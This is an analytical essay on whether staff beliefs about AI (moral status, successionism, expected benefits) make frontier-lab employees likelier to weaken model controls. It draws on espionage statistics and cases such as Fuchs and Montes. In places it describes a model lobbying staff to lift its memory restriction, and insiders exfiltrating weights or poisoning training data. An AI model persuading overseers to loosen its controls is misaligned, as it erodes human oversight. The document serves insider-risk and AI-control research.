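# Ideological sympathy as a vulnerability among AI lab staff

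## What the risk is and whom it concerns

Ideological sympathy is a conviction that makes the aims of a model, a movement or a foreign power seem worth helping for their own sake. Governments have long worried about it in their own employees, because some spies act from conviction. The worry now extends to staff at frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Some expect enormous benefits from AI, some think AI systems may deserve rights, and some would accept AI taking over from humans. Such beliefs might make them more open to arguments for weakening the controls on the models they build. Controls are the rules, permissions and technical barriers that limit what a model can do, who can access its weights and who can change those limits. Anyone who copies the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, has the model.

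### A request to loosen a restriction

Suppose an engineer at a lab works every day with an internal model that isn't allowed to keep notes between sessions. This restriction lets the people monitoring the model see everything it is working from. The engineer proposes lifting the restriction. Perhaps the model has argued, over some weeks, that wiping its memory every evening is unjust, or a friend outside the company has argued that a model with a memory would speed up drug research and that people die with each month of delay.

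A colleague alarmed by this proposal might be worried about what the engineer believes, how easily the engineer can be persuaded, what the engineer wants to do, or whether the engineer will break the rules. People can hold a belief for years, for example that the model could have interests, and still support every restriction they review. The belief may also make the engineer easier to persuade, meaning that the same argument would not have moved a colleague who lacked the belief. The proposal alone doesn't show this, since the argument may be good enough to persuade anyone. An engineer who wants to act can do so properly in many ways, including making the proposal, appealing to management, resigning, or reporting to a regulator under a whistleblower law. A breach occurs only if the engineer acts without authority, for example by switching the restriction off after the responsible team has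 refused, or by giving that team a false reason so that it agrees.

An engineer with administrator rights can often disable a safeguard without having the authority to decide that it should be disabled. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a US association, drew roughly this line between ability and authority when it defined insider threat largely through "acts in contravention of law or policy" that did or might do harm (INSA 2015). That definition needs an adjustment for labs, because a company policy could forbid a disclosure that the law protects, and an employee who makes such a disclosure has not betrayed anyone.

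A research director with the power to lift the restriction might also be persuaded by the same argument and lift it. This removes the control just as completely, but the director has acted within the rules, even if the decision is terrible. A lab can guard against such a decision by changing who makes it, but looking for disloyal staff would not help.

### What lab staff can change

*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) sorts controls into development (testing, training and code review), containment (the permissions and resources a model gets), oversight (monitoring and incident response) and governance (policy and standards). Different staff can affect each kind. Whoever prepares training data can influence what a model learns, a security engineer can widen its permissions or mute an alarm, and executives can release it before testing is complete.

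An insider does not need to be senior to do harm, though seniority helps. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), a report on hidden malicious behaviour in AI models, notes that insiders start with legitimate credentials. They can therefore poison training data, plant triggers that set off bad behaviour later, or steal weights without first breaking in. The report also cites a Chinese news account of an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by tampering with code, though little is public about the incident.

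Weights are a special case because a lab cannot take back a copy. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) includes employees and contractors with privileged access among those who could misuse or steal an internal model. It also cites research in which further training damaged a model's safety behaviour even when the user did not intend this. So a person who takes the weights out of a lab, whatever the motive, also removes most of the controls on them.

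Only a few people hold most of this access, partly by design. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) repeats advice from RAND, a US research institute, to reduce the number of people authorised to reach sensitive systems. Few people have the skills to build frontier AI, and for that reason the writer Jasmine Sun, in an interview that Qureshi summarised for 80,000 Hours, treats their personal beliefs as important for everyone else. Senior leaders can often override security controls and can justify unusual access, according to *AI Integrity* (2026).

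If a lab cuts the number of people with access to its model weights from, say, five hundred to twenty, it removes most of the potential thieves. It then depends on the judgement of those twenty, whose convictions may differ from those of staff overall. Surveys of all staff may therefore be a poor guide to the views of the people with access, which matter most here.

### Insiders, with or without malice

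CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, defines an insider in its *Insider Threat Mitigation* guidance as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. By this definition practically every employee is an insider, and the word carries no accusation. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reserves the word for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The wider definition suits a lab better, because a lab has to decide who gets access before anyone has betrayed anything. An insider here is a person whose authorised access lets them harm the organisation that granted it. Insider risk is the risk that they will use that access to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly" in the US Department of Commerce's words.

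This risk concerns staff who act without malice. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) note that the usual definitions of insider risk cover harm by someone who believes the act is righteous or harmless. An engineer who copies a model's weights to save it from deletion may see this as a rescue. Such a person might not recognise themselves in a training course on malicious insiders.

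Martin and Mercer distinguish insiders by how deliberately they act, how far an outsider directs them, how well they hide it, how much access they have, and when the inclination first appears. Most known insiders, they report, turned after joining. If lab staff are similar, a conviction that grows over months of work with a model deserves as much attention as one that the employee brought along on the first day. (Martin and Mercer, like Pistillo and colleagues, also treat AI models themselves as possible insiders, which is a different question: here the insider is always a person.)

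### Three beliefs, and what they imply about controls

The most ordinary belief at issue is that AI will bring great benefits and that caution delays them. If a model could help cure a disease, more people die with every month of extra testing, and a person who takes this seriously has an ongoing reason to resent slow approvals. Presumably few people would join a frontier lab without believing some of this. But people who believe it also have a reason to want good controls, because a disaster could delay the benefits by years.

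Belief in AI moral status is the view that some AI systems matter morally for their own sake, now or soon. In a May 2025 essay, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher now at Anthropic, described current practice as creating "maybe-conscious, maybe-suffering agents" and treating them like property. In an argument that appeals to this belief, memory wipes, retraining or confinement would be wrongs done to the model. The belief is not fringe among scholars. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks conscious AI is far off and may be impossible but still calls it "unwise to dismiss the possibility altogether". An Anthropic employee who is concerned for the model agrees with company policy. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* quotes the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude: "Anthropic genuinely cares about Claude's well-being".

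Even so, people outside the labs have begun to treat the view as grounds for suspicion. In *'Suicidal Compassion'*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, Sibarium (2026) presented Carlsmith as one of the Anthropic officials who think AI might be justified in "going rogue". Carlsmith's openly published essay is evidence of a belief, but not of any unauthorised act or wish to commit one. Carlsmith also warns of the opposite error, listing a greater risk of rogue AIs killing everyone among the possible harms of "a false and sloppy view" of AI moral status. So a person can believe in AI moral status and still see a strong reason to keep controls.

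Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humans as the dominant intelligence. *Alignment and Succession*, an essay hostile to the view, credits Andrew Critch with the name and distinguishes two forms. "Control" successionists think human judgement should not steer the future. "Experiential" successionists think a universe in which only AIs have experiences could be at least as worthwhile as one with people in it. The essay still accepts a mild version of control successionism, in which incorruptible AI systems take over some of the work of government. It judges that successionists are few but growing in influence.

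Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* gives two examples of successionists. One is Google co-founder Larry Page, who, as physicist Max Tegmark recalls, called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The other is Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who wants AI development to aim at a "worthy successor" to humanity. A successionist has less reason than most people to want humans to stay in control permanently. But anyone who insists that the successor be worthy has grounds to object if a half-tested model escapes this year.

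In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit suggests that successionism might spread because it makes AI progress and its dangers less painful to think about, by recasting human replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This is a hypothesis about culture, and showing that it applies to lab staff would require data on them. If Kulveit is right, the people who find these thoughts most painful could be more receptive to the ideology than those who never worried.

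### Convictions to compare them with

A fair assessment must also consider common convictions, such as fear of AI. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report, describes researchers who think the industry is racing ahead while safety lags. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) that one such worry led Jacob Coxon to leave Anthropic. Resigning is lawful, but a frightened employee who broke the rules would more likely sabotage a training run or leak documents than free a model, so the harm would be different.

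Support for open weights, the view that developers should publish model weights for anyone to use, may be the conviction that fits weight theft most closely. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an open letter that stresses the value of open-weight models and another that asks for AI development to be paced. Both letters are ordinary public advocacy, but an employee who thinks a model belongs to the public already has part of a justification for leaking it.

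National loyalty has the longest record in espionage, and AI companies have had espionage cases too. *AI Security Priorities* cites a former Google engineer who was convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, though that does not prove loyalty was the motive. Party politics is another possible motive. *AI Integrity* includes systematic ideological bias among the ways to subvert a model, and an employee who thinks an election matters more than a company rule could secretly slant a model's political answers.

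### Where the arguments come from

An argument can reach an employee from a model or from an outsider. In a 2022 exchange with the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, the model LaMDA produced the words "I am, in fact, a person." 80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* recounts that Lemoine became convinced it was sentient. A model that staff use all day can return to a subject many times, and it may have a lot of information about the person using it. An outsider can offer things that a model mostly cannot, such as in-person friendship or a place to send stolen weights.

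The two can be hard to tell apart. A foreign intelligence officer can pose as an AI-rights campaigner, and a model can write under a colleague's name. In September 2026, the US agency CISA revised its insider threat guide, adding material on AI used to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

Levy and colleagues study only persuasion that misleads or manipulates, and exclude sound, unbiased arguments. That scope makes sense for catching a deceptive model, but it is too narrow for studying how beliefs can make staff vulnerable, because an honest friend with a decent argument can also persuade someone to break a rule.

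### A claim that could turn out false

Put so that evidence could count against it, the claim is this: at equal access, people who hold belief X are more likely than their colleagues to weaken a control without authority when they receive an argument that fits X. With W for weakening a control without authority, F for receiving a fitting argument and *a* for a given level of access, it reads:

P(W | X, F, *a*) > P(W | not X, F, *a*)

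The condition of equal access matters because senior staff may hold X more often and also have more opportunities, in which case a raw count of incidents would mislead. The inequality alone does not show that the belief is what makes people receptive, however. Holders of X might simply be readier to cut corners, and might weaken a control just as easily for a story about a deadline. To rule that out, a test needs a second argument, N, that has nothing to do with X. If the belief matters in the way people fear, switching from N to F should raise the rate of unauthorised acts more among believers than among everyone else:

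P(W | X, F, *a*) − P(W | X, N, *a*) > P(W | not X, F, *a*) − P(W | not X, N, *a*)

Equal differences would count against the idea, and a smaller difference among believers would suggest the opposite. The opposite is plausible because someone who has thought about machine consciousness for ten years has met most of the arguments and may spot a bad one quickly. Levy and colleagues expect people with more expertise or stronger prior views to be harder to influence. But that expectation fits best when the argument contradicts the person's prior view, and an argument that fits X agrees with what believers already think. It is unclear which effect is larger.

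Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim indirectly. Espionage files can show how often ideological conviction was a motive, but they cover people who were caught and seldom record how many colleagues held the same beliefs and did nothing. Surveys can measure what staff think, but staff may not act on their views. Persuasion experiments measure changes of opinion, often among members of the public who have no security controls they could weaken. An incident at an AI company can prove that something is possible, but not how often it happens.

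A direct test would record lab staff's beliefs, later give them a realistic decision about a control, and vary the argument they hear. No such test is known. The closest work is by Levy and colleagues, who mention as a plausible scenario that a few key people come to think AI is sentient and "deserves to be free". They have designed experiments on whether AI can persuade people to make decisions that undermine control, but have not yet run them on humans, and they expect lab employees to be hard to recruit. They also surveyed eight researchers, who estimated on average that persuasion by a misaligned model would raise the chance of such a decision by roughly 20 to 30 percentage points. The estimates varied widely, and the survey questions did not distinguish staff who hold such beliefs about AI from other staff.

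The last step, from persuasion to an unauthorised act, would be hard to test even in a well-run experiment. Someone willing to break a rule for a cause has little reason to do it in a simulation, where breaking the rule would not help the cause.

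## Estimating how often belief motivates spies and insiders

Some of the most detailed public figures on why insiders turn come from American espionage cases. PERSEREC, a personnel security research centre in the US Department of Defense, has collected these cases since the 1980s. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, analysed the 209 people then in its database. Divided loyalties, meaning allegiance to another country or cause, were the only or main motive for about one in five of those who began spying before 1990, and for just over one in three of those who began later. The same database has produced figures of 57% and 22% for the recent spies. These figures measure different things, so using them to judge the risk at an AI lab requires knowing what each one measures.

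### How PERSEREC counts spies and motives

The coders worked mostly from newspapers, biographies and other published accounts. They counted people convicted of espionage, as well as people who defected, died before trial or accepted a lesser charge in a plea bargain, as long as the evidence of spying was clear. Herbig then grouped the 209 people by the year they began spying, rather than the year of arrest: 68 began in 1947–1979, 74 in the 1980s and 67 in 1990–2015.

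For each person, the coders listed every motive they could find and chose a main one if there were several. The options were money, divided loyalties, disgruntlement (usually resentment about treatment at work), ingratiation (the wish to please someone), coercion, thrills and recognition. Herbig concedes that ranking motives is subjective, because the coders relied on written sources rather than interviews with the spies.

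Money was the only or main motive for 30 of the 68 people in the earliest group (44%), 47 of the 74 who began spying in the 1980s (64%) and 25 of the 67 who began later (37%). For divided loyalties, the figures were 15 (22%), 13 (18%) and 24 (36%), making them almost as common as money in the latest group. But the coders found more than one motive for 45 of the 67 people in that group, compared with 24 of the 68 in the earliest.

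### Why the same database gives 57% and 22%

Nine years earlier, Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008) had found a bigger shift. Of the 37 people then known to have begun spying since 1990, 17 acted only or mainly from divided loyalties and 10 for money. Of the 136 who began before 1990, 22 acted only or mainly from divided loyalties and 77 for money. The Associated Press (2008) reported this as a turn from money to ideology, but included Herbig's warning that the 11 cases since 2000 were too few to establish a trend.

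The 57% is a share of only the 14 people, out of 37, who had a single motive. For 8 of those 14, it was divided loyalties. Herbig's executive summary leaves out this qualification, and so does Washingtonian's *The Evolving Motives of American Spies*, which presents 57% as a share of all cases. The article also reports that 74% of spies in the 1980s acted solely for money, but that was 26 of the 35 people with a single motive, or 37% of the decade's 70 known spies.

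The 2017 report's figure of 22% for divided loyalties is a share of all the motives recorded. The coders recorded 134 motives for the 67 recent spies, and 30 of those were divided loyalties. Each motive can be counted only once per person, so those 30 represent 30 spies, or 45% of the group. Likewise, the report's figure of 28% for money represents 37 spies, or 55%.

| Spies who began in 1990 or later | Money | Divided loyalties |
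|---|---|---|
| 2008 report: only motive, among people with a single motive | 1 of 14 (7%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| 2008 report: only or main motive, among everyone | 10 of 37 (27%) | 17 of 37 (46%) |
| 2017 report: only motive, among people with a single motive | 7 of 22 (32%) | 9 of 22 (41%) |
| 2017 report: only or main motive, among everyone | 25 of 67 (37%) | 24 of 67 (36%) |
| 2017 report: motive of any strength, among everyone | 37 of 67 (55%) | 30 of 67 (45%) |
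| 2017 report: share of all motives recorded | 37 of 134 (28%) | 30 of 134 (22%) |

Counting motives instead of people also distorts the trend. The share of people motivated by money rose from 60% in the earliest group to 78% in the 1980s, then fell to 55% in the latest group, slightly below where it started. Money's share of all motives fell more steeply, from 41% in the earliest group to 28% in the latest, because the average number of motives per person rose from about 1.5 to 2. Divided loyalties rose on either count, from 25% of people in the earliest group to 45% in the latest.

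Between the two reports, the number of people known to have begun spying since 1990 grew from 37 to 67. If the coders didn't reclassify many of the original 37, the difference in counts suggests that about 15 of the 30 additions acted only or mainly for money and about 7 from divided loyalties. So the shift towards spying out of conviction that made news in 2008 looked weaker once more cases were added.

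Some of the added cases also involved different offences. Nearly everyone in the two earlier groups committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, passing controlled national security information to a foreign government, but only 78% of the latest group did. The others leaked to the press, acted as unregistered foreign agents, broke export controls or stole trade secrets. Herbig thinks this wider range of offences is one reason divided loyalties have become more common. The subtraction doesn't obviously support that, although the published totals don't show how much of the change came from new offences and how much from new people.

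### Loyalty to a country or to an idea

The convictions that matter in an AI lab are ideas about AI, and most aren't tied to a country. Herbig's definition of divided loyalties covers people who help the country where they were born as well as people who believe in Communism or support a terrorist group. If most of the 30 recent cases involve loyalty to a country, a lab can learn more from them about foreign ties than about ideology.

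In Herbig's latest group, 17 of the 23 naturalised citizens (74%) had divided loyalties as a motive, compared with 13 of the 44 people born in the United States (30%). Naturalised citizens also made up a larger share of this group than of the earlier ones, so national attachment probably explains much of the total. But the rate among the native-born roughly doubled from about 15% in each earlier group, and Herbig warns against attributing the overall rise to naturalised citizens alone.

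Spies born in the United States can also have foreign attachments. Among the 44 native-born spies in the latest group, 19 had business or professional connections abroad and 14 had cultural ties, such as speaking another country's language at home. The published tables don't show how many of these people acted from divided loyalties.

The 2008 report identifies five of the 37 recent spies, or 14%, as devoted to Communism, a far smaller share than the 46% whose only or main motive was divided loyalties. All five spied for Cuba or North Korea, so even in these cases belief in Communism is hard to separate from sympathy with a state. Four others had tried to spy for al-Qaeda or related groups since 2000. A lab estimating how often people betray an employer for an idea, with no country involved, has perhaps a handful of American cases to use.

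### Counts from Europe and from other kinds of insider

FOI, the Swedish Defence Research Agency, has made similar counts for Europe. Its *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022) describes 62 people involved in known cases of infiltration or insider espionage in 2010–2021, 42 of whom had convictions. Jonsson (2024), in *Espionage by Europeans*, analysed court convictions from those years, following the design of the American studies. FOI's newest study, from 2026, covers 70 people convicted in 20 countries between 2008 and 2024. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex*, the researchers used open sources and interviews with prosecutors and journalists, and Russia was behind two-thirds of the cases.

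Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that more than half of the 70 received money. Røseth, a researcher interviewed for the article, considers money and excitement the most important factors in recruitment and ideology less important, because Russia has less political appeal than it once had. That reasoning is specific to Russia, and ideology could matter more when many people in an industry find a cause attractive.

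The mix of motives among convicted spies also depends on where the convictions happen. According to Breached.Company's summary of the FOI study, ties to Russia produce more ideological spies in eastern Europe, while money and personal dissatisfaction matter more in western Europe. The summary lists 19 convictions in Estonia and 8 in Germany. If Germany prosecuted as many spies as Estonia does, money might look like a more common motive across Europe, even if people's reasons for spying hadn't changed. Just under half of the cases in the summary involve people with security clearances. Many of the others did small jobs, such as photographing ports, and had little in common with an engineer who has access to model weights.

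Payment is a poor guide to a spy's motive. In Herbig's data, 34 of the 50 recent American spies whose payment is known (68%) received nothing. But about half of all the unpaid spies since 1947 got nothing because the authorities stopped them before they could hand anything over. Only 24 of the 94 unpaid spies in that period, about a quarter, acted out of ideology or divided loyalties and never asked for money. A paid spy can also be a believer, since a foreign service may pay an agent who would have helped for free.

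Other insider databases cover acts closer to weakening a control, but they group cases by what the insider did. CERT's *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure* describes more than 700 American cases of IT sabotage, fraud, theft of intellectual property and espionage, all of which led to a guilty finding in court. *Insider Misuse of IT Systems*, from the UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, draws on the centre's own collection of cases and other sources. It sorts most IT misuse into categories such as stealing information, corrupting a process, sabotage, and helping outsiders break into a network, and mentions employees who used USB sticks to install malware on their employer's systems. All of these acts could happen at a lab, but the categories don't show how many of the insiders believed in a cause.

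PERSEREC itself has moved in this direction. Its study *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) covers cases from 1985 to 2017 in which people removed resources from the Department of Defense without permission, whether or not they were spies.

### How far to trust the shares

All of these counts include only spies who were caught. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) notes that a public database must miss spies whose cases remain classified, spies whom the government identified but chose not to prosecute, and spies whom nobody has found. It attributes the apparent peaks and troughs in American spying mainly to changes in prosecution policy. From 1954 a secret agreement let the CIA decide whether to refer its own staff to the Justice Department, and few cases involving intelligence officers became public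 until President Ford ended the agreement in 1976. New laws in 1978 and 1980 then made it easier to watch suspects and to protect secrets in court, and the number of public cases tripled in the 1980s. Money was also the dominant motive in that decade, so part of the pattern in motives may reflect whom the government prosecuted.

Nobody knows whether this makes conviction look more or less common than it is. A spy who takes no money has no unexplained wealth to attract attention, so believers may escape detection more often. But a person who leaks documents to the public gives investigators an obvious place to start.

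The estimate also depends on the period studied. PERSEREC's main database leaves out most spies of the Second World War, when, according to Herbig and Wiskoff, several hundred Americans worked for the Soviets. One was the physicist Theodore Hall, who gave away atomic secrets because he feared an American monopoly. Adding wartime cases like Hall's would raise the historical share of spies motivated by belief, perhaps by a lot, and the rise since 1990 might then look like a partial return to an older pattern.

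Motives are also hard to judge from the outside. Herbig notes that spies tend to see their past intentions generously once they are caught, and that for some of them this later account is the only evidence of motive. Many say they were helping someone. An engineer who passed documents to Israel, for example, told the judge that he had meant no harm to the United States. People are surely more comfortable thinking of themselves as helpers than as traitors, so these accounts may overstate the role of belief. Court records could understate it, because a payment is easier to prove.

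John Irvin goes further and argues that people spy to relieve an intolerable sense of personal failure by boosting their ego, and that ideology, like money or revenge, is only a means to that end. He takes the idea that failure is the cause from the psychiatrist David Charney, whose evidence, as Herbig describes it, includes clinical interviews with three spies who wanted money. This is thin support for a theory of all spies, and the theory would be hard to refute, since most people have failed at something. Still, if Irvin is even partly right, the share of cases attributed to ideology measures which justifications were available to people who were already unhappy. A lab where people discuss AI rights every day would supply many such justifications, and an engineer might adopt one only after becoming disgruntled.

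The biggest gap is still the colleagues who shared a spy's convictions and did nothing, because without them nobody can turn a share of rule-breakers into a risk. If *s* is the share of rule-breakers who hold a belief, and *p* is its share among all staff with the same access, then the risk for believers relative to everyone else is:

[*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

Suppose that 36% of the people who broke the rules at a lab held some belief about AI. If only 5% of staff with the same access held it, believers would be about eleven times as likely as others to break the rules. If 36% of staff held it, believers would be just as likely as others to do so, and if 60% held it, they would be less than half as likely. The 36% for divided loyalties can't simply go into the formula as *s*, because a spy may hold a conviction and still act mainly for money. Belief in the benefits of AI is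 probably so common at frontier labs that a long list of rule-breakers who shared it would be weak evidence that the belief makes people more likely to break the rules.

### What a lab can use

The counts give labs a reason to look beyond money. Of the 67 recent spies, 30 had no financial motive on record, so checks for debt or sudden wealth could easily have missed them. Herbig could tell how 66 of the recent spies started: 39 volunteered, friends or family recruited 11, and foreign intelligence services recruited 16, about a quarter. If labs resemble governments in this respect, training staff to spot foreign recruiters would help with a minority of cases.

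Ingratiation, the wish to please a relative, friend, lover or handler, may be the most underrated motive in the data. It was a motive for 6 people in the earliest group, 12 in the 1980s and 22 of the 67 since 1990. An engineer who loosens a restriction because of an attachment to a particular model might fit this category better than divided loyalties. The data include no such case, and none in which the recruiter talked with the target all day as part of ordinary work, as a model could.

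Other features of the data also fit AI labs poorly. The people in it mostly handed over information, which resembles stealing weights but not muting an alarm or approving a release that should have waited. Many had passed a government background check, and they risked life in prison for spying, while a lab employee may face much milder penalties. The database also counts some acts of conscience as espionage because the law did. For example, it includes a Navy lawyer who sent a legal defence group the names of Guantánamo detainees, which the government later released. A lab that copied this approach could count lawful whistleblowers as spies.

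The definition of divided loyalties also requires more than holding a belief, because the person must put a commitment before their own country. The equivalent in a lab would be an engineer who puts a model's interests, or the arrival of a cure, above the lab's authority to decide what the model may do.

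## Learning from spies who acted on conviction

A database of motives can show how many spies acted on a belief, but a lab that wants to intervene in time also needs to know how events unfolded, and five cases help with this. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall were physicists who gave the Soviet Union secrets of the first atomic bombs. Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst, and Victor Manuel Rocha, a US ambassador, both worked for Cuba. Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist, offered American secrets to a friendly government in 2025. Useful questions about each case are whether the person held the belief before gaining access, who made the first approach, what reason the person gave, what they handed over, what colleagues and vetters noticed, and how the authorities found out.

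### Fuchs and the two compartments

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the closest historical parallel to a frontier AI lab. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for the US Congress, about 200,000 people took part in the American, British and Canadian work, but only a few hundred knew enough to give the Soviet Union sweeping information.

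Fuchs was one of those few hundred. He joined the German Communist Party in 1931, according to Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, and fled Germany when Hitler took power. About ten years after he joined the party, the physicist Rudolf Peierls brought him into secret bomb research in Birmingham. When Fuchs learned what the work was for, he decided to tell the Soviets and found a contact through another Communist. He later said he had complete confidence in Soviet policy and believed the Western allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight each other to death. Because Fuchs trusted the Soviet Union in particular, Hall better fits the common description of the atomic spies as scientists who thought no single country should have the bomb.

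Klaus Fuchs's help to the Soviets grew in steps. In his confession, excerpted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he recalls that he first meant only to tell them that work on a bomb was under way. When they asked for details, he gave them mainly his own results. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons, he explained the principle of the plutonium bomb, an act he called "the worst I have done". After the war he began to hold some things back, and he last handed over information in early 1949. This account may be too tidy, because elsewhere in the confession he says he had no hesitation in giving everything he knew. He also dated the start of his spying to 1942, but a Soviet file quoted by Spartacus Educational lists him as a source from August 1941.

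Fuchs did all this while living among people he liked. In a passage read to the court, he said he had used Marxist philosophy to keep his thoughts in "two separate compartments". In one, he could be "free and easy and happy with other people", because he trusted the other to stop him if he came close to giving himself away. Looking back, he called this a "controlled schizophrenia". When he left prison in 1959, Time reported that he had told the authorities it kept him from feeling that he was betraying his friends.

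If this is true, his friendliness was genuine, and even an observant colleague would have seen no pretence. An engineer at an AI lab could likewise sincerely enjoy working with the safety team while secretly helping a model get around that team's restrictions. But the separation didn't last. After the war, Fuchs came to doubt Soviet policy and grew attached to his colleagues at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. He missed one meeting with his contact because he was ill, then chose to miss the next. Nobody can check what he felt, and he gave his account to an interrogator while facing prosecution, but his conduct is consistent with it.

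British officials knew early on that Fuchs might be a Communist. The German consul in Bristol had denounced him as a left-wing agitator, and by 1941 the government knew that Gestapo reports named him as a Communist. But Nazi officials made many such accusations against refugees, and Britain had no way to check this one. The writer Rebecca West, quoted by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, thought a wartime tribunal had even counted his party membership in his favour, as proof that he opposed the Nazis. Officials at first wanted to keep the purpose of the research from him. Peierls objected that Fuchs would be useless unless he knew exactly what the team was trying to do, and the officials relented. The Americans later accepted Britain's assurance about him without making their own inquiries.

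Colleagues saw Fuchs as a quiet, hard-working man who followed the security rules carefully. "If he was a spy, he played his role absolutely perfectly," said Hans Bethe, his superior at Los Alamos. Bethe also told the FBI that Fuchs had never tried to draw secrets out of colleagues, and hardly needed to, since he knew as much as anyone.

AFSA (1950), a memo from the American codebreaking agency of that name, records that investigators identified Fuchs in August 1949 as the source called REST in decoded Soviet messages. MI5, the British security service, then tapped his telephone and followed him for months, but found no evidence of spying. Prosecutors couldn't use the decoded messages in court. According to The National Archives, his conviction depended entirely on his confession, and he received a 14-year sentence.

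### Hall and the fear of a monopoly

Hall was 18 when he came to Los Alamos in 1944 from Harvard, where he had moved in left-wing circles. That autumn he took leave in New York, where he and a friend went looking for a Soviet contact. He then passed on information about the plutonium bomb's design. Decades later he explained that he had feared what the United States might do if it alone had the bomb, especially if a depression followed the war. He also admitted that he had misjudged the Soviet state.

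Hall's general politics predated his job, but his fear of an American monopoly depended on knowing that the bomb was coming. Similarly, a researcher might join an AI lab with no strong views about who should own advanced AI, see what an unreleased model can do, and decide that no single company should have it. A background check before hiring would not detect this conviction because it would not exist yet.

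Other spies on the project may have reasoned as Hall did. The Federation of American Scientists suggested in 1994 that some had wanted a quick "balance of terror" to prevent a nuclear war or a Western first strike. The Federation was guessing about people it could not name. The US government did not publicly release the decoded messages that exposed Hall until 1995 and 1996.

Investigators had known about Hall since around 1950. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but he admitted nothing and was never charged. The government had similar evidence against Fuchs, and the main difference was that Fuchs confessed. Anyone studying convicted atomic spies in the 1980s would therefore have learned about Fuchs, who trusted the Soviet Union, but not about Hall, who feared a nuclear monopoly. Hall's reasoning is closer to arguments heard about AI today.

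### Montes and the warnings in her file

Montes had a security clearance before she developed the conviction that led her to spy. Her case is unusually well documented. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) drew on interviews with 78 people and more than 250,000 pages of records. According to the review, a background check in 1980, when she worked at the Justice Department, described her as loyal and very moral. She leaned left but took little part in politics.

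That changed while she was studying Latin America at Johns Hopkins University from 1982 to 1984. She became outraged by American support for the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Another student, who was secretly working for Cuban intelligence, heard her say so and asked whether she would translate some news articles about Nicaragua for friends. Over dinner in New York that December, she met one of the friends, a Cuban intelligence officer, and agreed at once to help. In 1985 she moved to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, because her old job gave her little of use to the cause. She later insisted that the move was her own idea, although her lawyer had told prosecutors that the Cubans steered her there.

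Montes believed she had a "moral right" to inform Cuba and said she would have refused payment. Her original concern was Nicaragua, but that reason no longer applied after Nicaraguans voted out their left-wing government in 1990. She kept spying because she feared the United States would invade Cuba. By then she had spent five years in a secret role that she found morally rewarding, and she may have needed a cause to justify it. Similarly, an insider acting on behalf of an AI model might not stop even if the lab gave the model what the insider first demanded.

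She memorised what she read and wrote it out afterwards instead of taking documents home, so the guards who searched bags at the door had nothing to find. She also refused to look for material outside her own field. An engineer can't memorise model weights, but could easily remember how a safeguard works or which requests it fails to catch.

Vetters had at least three chances to look harder at Montes. In 1986 they learned that a Justice Department official had questioned her loyalty because she opposed American policy in Nicaragua. She replied that a citizen may disagree with the government, and the DIA let her keep her clearance. In 1991 she admitted giving false information when she applied to the agency. A reviewer noted a tendency to "twist the truth", but expected no action because the lie was six years old. In 1996 a DIA employee reported a concern about her, and security staff found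 too little to justify an investigation. She also passed a polygraph test.

The lie deserved more weight than the other warnings. Montes's answer about disagreeing with the government was correct, and many loyal employees could have given it. Being questioned about her opinions also taught her to hide them. After her arrest, she told investigators that she had been much more careful about voicing her views from then on. A lab that asks staff about their beliefs risks teaching them to hide those beliefs too.

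Meanwhile, managers gave her the hard assignments and several awards, though some colleagues found her cold and rigid. Many colleagues knew her views on Nicaragua and Cuba, but none thought them extreme enough to worry about. The 1996 report proved useful only in 2000, when the DIA investigator who had handled it learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, and thought of her. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, and she received a 25-year sentence. A counterintelligence official told the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General that the authorities had caught her only "because we got lucky".

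### Rocha, Laatsch and the undercover agents

Unlike Montes, who kept quiet about her politics, Rocha pretended to hold the opposite views. According to prosecutors, he began helping Cuba in about 1973, eight years before he joined the State Department, where he became ambassador to Bolivia. In 2022 and 2023 he met an undercover FBI agent who claimed to represent Cuban intelligence. Rocha called the United States "the enemy", spoke proudly of his decades of work for Cuba, and said he had built a reputation as a right-winger to protect himself. The FBI arrested him in December 2023. He pleaded guilty the following year and received a 15-year sentence.

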